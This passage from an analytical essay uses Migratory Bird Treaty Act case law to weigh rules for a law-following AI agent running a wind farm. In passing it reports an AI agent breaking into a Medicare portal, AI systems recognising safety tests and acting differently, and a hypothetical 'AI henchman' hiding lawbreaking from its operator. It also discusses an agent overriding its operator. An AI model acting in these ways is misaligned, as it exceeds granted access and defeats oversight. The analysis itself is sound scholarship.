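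## What the cases imply for an AI agent that must obey the law

If a power company puts an AI agent in charge of a wind farm and tells it to obey the law, the turbines will still kill some birds however the agent runs them. The agent's developer therefore has to decide which deaths count as breaking the law, and courts in the bird cases have disagreed about that.

### Which facts went with a conviction

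| Case | Lawful activity | Known hazard? | Prior warning | Cheap precaution | How the birds died | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMC | Making pesticides | Knew of the deaths, but not at first the cause | Earlier fish kill; agreement with the state | Testing the sump | Poisoned pond | Conviction upheld |
| Corbin Farm | Spraying a field | Disputed | Pesticide label | Not spraying near feeding ducks | Poison | One count per defendant survived |
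| Rollins | Spraying a field | Unclear | None | Farmer had taken due care | Poison | Case dismissed |
| Moon Lake | Supplying electricity | Yes | Requests to fix the poles | Guards, about $150 a pole | Electrocution | Guilty plea |
| Apollo | Producing oil | Yes | Letter from the Service | Covering the pipes | Trapped in equipment | Conviction upheld |
| Walker, 2007 | Producing oil | No | None that reached him | Covering the pipes | Trapped in equipment | Conviction reversed |
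| Walker, 2008 | Producing oil | Yes | Agents' search the year before | Capped the pipes but not the louvers | Trapped in equipment | Conviction upheld |
| CITGO | Refining oil | Yes, for years | The company's own staff | Nets | Oil in open tanks | Convictions reversed |
| Newton County | Logging | Yes | Objections from conservation groups | None discussed | Felling of nest trees | No violation |
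| Seattle Audubon | Logging | Yes | Objections from conservation groups | None discussed | Loss of habitat | No violation of the bird Act |
| Duke, PacifiCorp, ESI | Wind power | Yes | Advice before they built | None as cheap as a net | Turbine blades | Guilty pleas |

Who lost in these cases depended a good deal on which court heard the case, and not on whether the kind of work was lawful, since all of it was. Apollo and CITGO both knew that birds were dying in their equipment and had heard of a simple remedy, but Apollo lost in the Tenth Circuit and CITGO won in the Fifth.

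Where courts were willing to apply the Act to unintended deaths, the outcome mostly followed what the defendant knew. Walker was not held liable for the birds he didn't know about, but he was for the one that died after agents had searched his equipment. The two spraying cases differ similarly, since the pesticide label in the Corbin Farm case warned about waterfowl and Rollins had no warning.

FMC spent millions on precautions and Walker capped his pipes, but neither effort was a defence in court. Precautions probably mattered more before a case reached court, because the Fish and Wildlife Service usually pursued companies that had ignored its advice. Prosecutors seldom charged people who had received no warning, so judges had few chances to acquit them. The table therefore probably makes warnings look more important to judges than they were.

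The directness of the harm explains only the owl case, where the birds would have died from losing their forest. It doesn't explain why CITGO and FMC were decided differently, because CITGO's ducks died as directly as FMC's geese.

### Three rules for an agent

A developer could draw at least three rules from these cases.

Under a **directed-act rule**, the agent must not do anything aimed at a protected bird, such as shooting, trapping or poisoning it, but it may leave an oil tank open even if ducks die in it. The CITGO decision and the restored Interior Department opinion adopt this reading.

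Under a **precaution rule**, the agent must avoid deaths that it can foresee and could prevent with reasonable precautions. No appeals court has adopted exactly this rule. The Tenth Circuit asks whether the defendant could foresee the death but does not accept reasonable care as a defense. Canadian law does, and Judge MacBride left the possibility open in the Corbin Farm case.

Under a **zero-harm rule**, the agent must avoid every death the Act prohibits. Judge Curtin's instruction to the FMC jury would amount to this rule if it were given to an agent as an order. Strict liability normally makes a company pay for harm rather than ordering it to cause none. In Shavell's model, a company that pays for every dead bird still runs its plant, and the payments lead it to choose a sensible amount of care and activity. An agent under a zero-harm rule has no such choice and must avoid anything that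 might kill a bird.

All three rules forbid the first of the two recent harms from AI systems, breaking into the Medicare portal, because the agent chose the break-in as a means to its goal. The rules differ on the second, crawlers overloading Wikimedia's servers. A directed-act rule allows it, and a precaution rule requires the crawlers to slow down. A zero-harm rule would probably end crawling, since a company cannot know which request will overload a site.

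### One hundred turbines

Suppose the agent runs 100 turbines, each of which kills an average of 0.05 protected birds a year. The expected number of deaths is five. If the deaths are independent and the expected number is *λ*, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−*λ*),

which is 99.3 percent when *λ* is 5. Now suppose the agent can pause the turbines during the hours when most birds are flying past, which cuts the expected number to two. The chance of at least one death is still 86.5 percent.

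| How the agent runs the farm | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one | Directed-act rule | Precaution rule | Zero-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 turbines, no pauses | 5 | 99.3% | Complies | Violates, if pausing is cheap | Violates |
| 100 turbines, with pauses | 2 | 86.5% | Complies | Complies | Violates |
| One turbine, no pauses | 0.05 | 4.9% | Complies | Violates, if pausing is cheap | Violates |
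| No turbines | 0 | 0% | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Only the precaution rule distinguishes careful operation from careless operation. The directed-act rule allows both, and the zero-harm rule forbids both.

A compromise that forbids only actions likely to break the law hardly helps if the Act prohibits every death. If the limit were a 50 percent chance of breaking the law, the agent could not run the farm, even with pauses. At 5 percent, it could run only one turbine without pauses or two with them. A limit of 90 percent would allow the farm to run with pauses but not without them, but few people would call an agent law-abiding if it may do things that are 90 percent likely to be crimes.

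The result also depends on how much the agent considers at once. Running one turbine for one hour has about a one in 175,000 chance of killing a bird, so an agent that judges each hour separately will never pause. A hundred agents running one turbine each would all stay under the 5 percent limit without pausing, but together would kill five birds a year. The same problem arose with Moon Lake's power poles.

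An agent that tries to minimise its chance of committing an offence has poor incentives too. Reducing expected deaths from five to four lowers the chance of at least one death by about 1 percentage point, while reducing them from one to zero lowers it by 63 points. The agent therefore gains almost nothing from its first precautions, which are likely to be the cheapest.

Expected deaths are a much better measure. Pausing prevents three deaths in five, and the proportion is the same for one turbine or a hundred. But somebody must decide how much a death matters. Suppose the pauses cost $60,000 a year in lost electricity, or $20,000 for each death they prevent. Under its plea agreement, ESI must pay $29,623 for each further eagle killed, and an agent using that price would pause. If the pauses cost $150,000 a year, or $50,000 for each death prevented, it would not. The Act sets no price per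 bird, so an operator or regulator would have to choose one, or set a yearly limit as eagle permits do.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of designing AI systems to follow the law. It leaves developers to decide whether to demand a formal guarantee of compliance or accept a probabilistic one. Under the broad reading of the Act, a wind farm can guarantee compliance only by switching off all its turbines. A probabilistic standard is workable, but it should limit the number of deaths rather than the probability of a violation.

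A regulator who judges the farms by counting carcasses at the end of the year will sometimes be wrong. The careless farm has about a one in eight chance of killing two birds or fewer, and the careful farm has about a one in nineteen chance of killing five or more. Over five years the expected totals are 25 and 10, which are easier to tell apart. The agent's record of when it paused would be better evidence than one year's count.

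### What it means for an agent to aim at birds

Applying a directed-act rule requires a way to tell what an agent is aiming at. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this to say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

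Suppose the agent values the wind farm's electricity at 100 and each dead bird at −1. If the turbines would kill five birds, running them is worth 100 − 5 = 95, and stopping them is worth 0.

- If the same electricity would arrive even with the turbines stopped, stopping would be worth 100, which is at least as good as 95. The agent therefore intends to produce electricity.
- If the same five birds would die even with the turbines stopped, stopping would be worth −5, which is much worse than 95. The agent therefore does not intend the deaths.

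In general, if the agent follows policy *π*, it intends the outcomes in a set *Y* when there is an alternative policy *π′* such that

E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π′*, with *Y* fixed as *π* would have made it],

where *U* is the agent's utility and no smaller set satisfies the condition. The last requirement keeps side effects out. Fixing both the electricity and the deaths would also satisfy the inequality, since stopping would then be worth 95, but fixing the electricity alone is enough.

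A person can know about a side effect without intending it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. CITGO's managers were in a similar position with the ducks. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what a person wants. Under that definition, the careless wind farm's operator probably intends to kill at least one bird, because the chance of doing so is 99.3 percent. The careful farm's operator, with a chance of 86.5 percent, perhaps does not. The earlier problem with probability limits therefore applies here too.

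The definition does treat an agent's chosen means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and operate the machine, because it would skip either step if somebody had already done it. By the same test, OpenAI's agent intended to break into the Medicare portal, since it could have skipped the break-in if the data had been open to it.

The formal definition also resolves a puzzle from Judge Caproni's ruling, about a worker who hoses nests off a bridge before painting it. He needs both the dirt and the nests gone. Even if one were certain to come off without hosing, he would still have to hose to remove the other, so he intends to remove both. He does not intend to kill the chicks, because he would have had to hose the bridge even if the nests had been empty. A rule against acts whose purpose is to kill birds would excuse him, but a rule against acts directed at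 birds or their nests would not. The department's lawyers had treated these as one rule.

However, a formal definition does not settle how to describe the outcome. A hunter who shoots a protected bird, mistaking it for an unprotected one, intends to kill that bird but does not intend to kill a protected bird. The Act makes him guilty, so the agent's designers would have to define the forbidden outcome as the death of a bird, whatever the agent believes about its species.

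The earlier definition can wrongly count an outcome as intended when the agent cannot influence it, which matters for machines. To decide which outcome an agent intends, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the best outcome its action could lead to. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app that earns the most when a user falls asleep with it running, though the app cannot influence whether the user falls asleep. Under the earlier definition, the app intends its users to watch only when they are asleep. The later definition excludes outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can affect.

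Developers can also test for an agent's intentions by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent then acts differently. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about aspirin, it told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. For the wind farm, a developer could simulate a year in which the same birds will die whatever the agent does. If the agent runs the turbines exactly as before, killing those birds was not its reason for running them.

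The test can misidentify a system's intent. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused after the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but more likely the added sentence revealed what the text was about. Kolt and colleagues also note that AI systems sometimes recognise safety tests, and such a system might behave differently in a simulated wind farm than in a real one. Even a perfect test would only support a directed-act rule, which permits the careless wind farm.

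### Blame for a skipped precaution

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a second definition that suits a precaution rule better, because it doesn't involve intention. An agent's degree of blame for a bad outcome, compared with an alternative it could have chosen, is

*δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*,

where *δ* is how much more likely the outcome was under the agent's choice, *c* is the extra cost of the alternative, and *N* sets how much cost should count as an excuse. A larger *N* makes cost less of an excuse.

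If pausing is the only alternative, its cost is 60, and *N* is 200, then cost reduces the blame by 30 percent. If the bad outcome is "at least one bird dies", *δ* is 0.993 − 0.865, or about 0.13, and the blame for not pausing is only 0.09. If the outcome is "more than two birds die", *δ* is 0.875 − 0.323, or about 0.55, and the blame is 0.39, even though the agent has done the same thing. A developer who used this measure with the Act's own unit, a single dead bird, would assign almost no blame to a large and careless wind farm.

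The definition is more useful for dealing with ignorance, because the probabilities do not have to be those the agent actually believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and kills a patient with a heart condition. They would judge him by what he would have believed if he had read the warnings. On that approach, Walker might not have escaped liability for the birds already lying in his equipment. An AI agent can usually search its own records easily, so it would have very little excuse for not knowing what is in them.

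It is still hard to assign blame for harm that many parties cause together. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a group of fishermen catches so much that the fish stock collapses. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so his own restraint would have changed nothing and his blame is close to zero. The group as a whole is fully to blame, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide that blame among its members. Wind turbines mostly avoid this problem because each one kills its own birds, and an operator can add up the expected deaths without knowing what its neighbours do. The operators of the crawlers that scrape Wikimedia are in the same position as the fishermen.

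### Who answers for the agent

The Act punishes people and organisations, and an AI agent is neither. If the wind farm's agent breaks the Act, prosecutors would probably charge the company that runs the farm. Because the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence, they would not have to show that the agent had a guilty mind.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want the law to go further and treat agents themselves as "legal actors" with duties but no rights. They argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They mainly propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

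They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that breaks the law whenever that benefits the person it works for. A henchman in charge of an oil pit would buy a net only if it cost less than the expected fine. A law-following agent would treat the prohibition on killing birds as a reason in itself to buy one.

Many other offences require a guilty mind, including a criminal violation of the eagle statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer what an agent knew from evidence such as its instructions, its written reasoning and the information it received. A court might treat an agent as knowing anything that somebody had entered into it, which they compare to the rule that a corporation has notice of what is in its own records. If courts applied that rule to bird deaths, a company would struggle to claim that it didn't know about carcass reports its agent had processed, even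 if no employee had read them.

They also suggest a test that doesn't depend on the agent's mental state. An agent would break the law if it committed the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This test suits their example, a false statement made to obtain property, because an honest agent can avoid making such statements. But it works badly for the wind farm, where the agent expects some deaths even when it pauses the turbines. The agent would break the law whether or not it paused them, as it would under the Tenth Circuit's test.

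A foreseeability test also becomes stricter as agents get better at prediction. It protected Walker in 2007 because he didn't know that birds crawled into his pipes. An agent that predicted bird movements very well would foresee nearly every death, so the test would be almost the same as a zero-harm rule. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the general problem that law made by and for humans may be ineffective or inappropriate for governing superhuman agents.

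Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, begin with the people and companies that use AI. They do not think today's agents have intentions as humans do, and they worry that companies could escape liability by delegating work to AI. They would judge an agent's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold its operator responsible. The operator would face strict liability wherever a human would for the same conduct. They argue that legal tests of what a person really intended sometimes serve to protect human freedom, for example by not frightening people out of speaking, and that a program has no such freedom to protect.

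This is convincing for the precaution rule, which doesn't depend on intent, but it is harder to combine with the directed-act rule. Ayres and Balkin would, where necessary, presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a court applied that presumption to CITGO's tanks, the ducks' deaths would count as intended if an AI agent managed the tanks, but not if a human did. Ayres and Balkin might answer that the prohibited act must itself be aimed at birds, so the presumption isn't needed. But their argument gives no reason to punish a company more heavily because it automated the job.

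Some participants at a Cambridge workshop repeatedly raised the worry that treating an agent as a legal actor would draw attention away from its developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). Others worried that an agent with duties would also need rights, such as a right to appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues had already answered the first concern by saying that developers and users would themselves have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law.

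Later writers have tried to avoid giving agents a new legal status. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a person. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute or replace. Some AI agents may have no identifiable human in that role. A wind farm's owner is easy to find, so her concern applies more to anonymous crawlers.

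Another objection is technical. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) questions whether developers can build lasting legal compliance into an agent. The coding tests give this doubt some support, since Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written project rule.

### A law that nobody fully enforces

An agent that automatically obeys every law comes close to perfect enforcement, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that people often resent such enforcement even for laws they approve of, such as speed limits. Perfect compliance could also give force to rules that officials rarely enforce and that legislators never meant anyone to apply so strictly.

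The Migratory Bird Treaty Act, read broadly, is an extreme example of a law that depends on prosecutors' restraint. The Second Circuit could uphold FMC's conviction without treating motorists as criminals because it trusted prosecutors not to charge drivers who hit birds. An agent that enforces the Act against itself has no prosecutor to make that choice. If its developers gave it the broad reading and a zero-harm rule, it would have to refuse to drive a car. To let it drive, they would have to write into its instructions the exceptions that officials have made by not bringing cases.

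O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents should not follow every law with equal rigour. They think refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and that requiring agents to obey every law may be too burdensome. But it would be a mistake to leave the bird Act out of the laws an agent must obey entirely, because the agent would then have less reason than a human manager to put a net over a pit.

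A standard of reasonable care would avoid both extremes, and the workshop discussed how to define it. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an AI system as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Because this test uses a rate, the number of turbines an agent runs doesn't affect the result. But if every wind farm runs without pauses and kills 0.05 birds per turbine, an agent that never pauses its turbines is average and passes. If half of the farms start pausing and their rate falls to 0.02, the average drops to 0.035 and the same agent fails. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to adopt good practice only after others have done so.

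Letting the agent judge what is reasonable has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI describes research in which human jurors gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, and language models showed the same bias. An agent in an oilfield where nobody nets the pits might conclude that even a cheap net is unnecessary.

### When the courts and the government disagree

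Under the Interior Department's current opinion, killing a bird unintentionally is lawful almost everywhere. The Tenth Circuit's decisions still make many such killings criminal in six states. An agent told to obey the law needs some way to choose between the opinion and the decisions.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an agent could decide what the law requires. It could interpret the law for itself, but it might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule. Prediction is the better method here, because a careful reader of the statute could agree with either Jorjani or Caproni about "kill". Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could choose an interpretive method such as textualism, which relies on a law's wording. Textualism would not settle this dispute, since both sides have good arguments from the wording.

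The agent's prediction will depend on location. For an oil pit where ducks have already died, it should expect a conviction in Kansas but probably not in Texas. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the system's servers, developer and users among the possible bases for choosing which law applies, but for pits and turbines the obvious choice is the law of the place where they are located.

The agent should predict what a court would decide if somebody brought the case, and ignore the chance that nobody will. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent must not count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon, because these affect the outcome without making the conduct legal. Relying on a prosecutor's lack of interest is less objectionable, but that doesn't make the conduct legal either, and a later administration could still bring charges up to five years after each death.

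An agent working for the Interior Department is in a different position, because the opinion binds the department's staff. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government agents to refuse to follow a legal interpretation that the president has adopted.

They also warn about concentrating power. If every agent immediately adopted the latest ruling, one trial judge could change how wind farms operate across the country. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of trial judges should hear disputes over the law that governs agents. Caproni's decision stopped the Interior Department from relying on the Jorjani opinion. Other trial judges remained free to reject her reading of "kill", but a million agents programmed to obey any federal judge would all have adopted it at once.

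Often the agent doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. A net over the pit is lawful on every reading and removes nearly all the risk. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" on how AI systems should behave. A company in Texas can tell its agent to use nets even though the Fifth Circuit would probably not punish the company for leaving them off. The choice of reading matters mainly for expensive precautions, such as stopping the turbines for a whole migration season.

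### When to ask the operator

The wind farm's agent makes 876,000 decisions a year if it considers each turbine every hour, and it can't ask about all of them. It can ask once about the whole plan, including which reading of the Act to assume, how many bird deaths to accept, and how much electricity to give up to prevent one.

After that, the agent should check with the operator again when something changes that would matter to a court. For example, once a first carcass is found at a new site, the company can foresee the next one. The agent should also ask before taking a step that is hard to reverse, such as choosing where to put new turbines.

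Telling the operator may not be enough. CITGO's managers heard about dying birds for years and did nothing. Some operators may prefer not to hear, since each report is evidence of what they knew. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI henchman might hide its lawbreaking from the person it works for, so that the person can plausibly deny knowing about it. A developer could reduce this danger by building the agent to keep a carcass count that the operator cannot switch off.

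If the operator of the Kansas pit reads the agent's report and tells it to leave the pit uncovered, a law-following agent should refuse, but refusing does not help the ducks, because the pit is already open. *Superintelligence and Law* treats fulfilling positive legal duties as part of an agent's compliance, along with refraining from unlawful acts. Here that would mean ordering a net, or stopping the flow of oil, against the operator's instructions. It seems excessive to let an agent overrule its operator about a misdemeanour whose meaning the courts still dispute. It would be better if the operator, when first putting the agent in charge of the pit, authorised it to buy nets.
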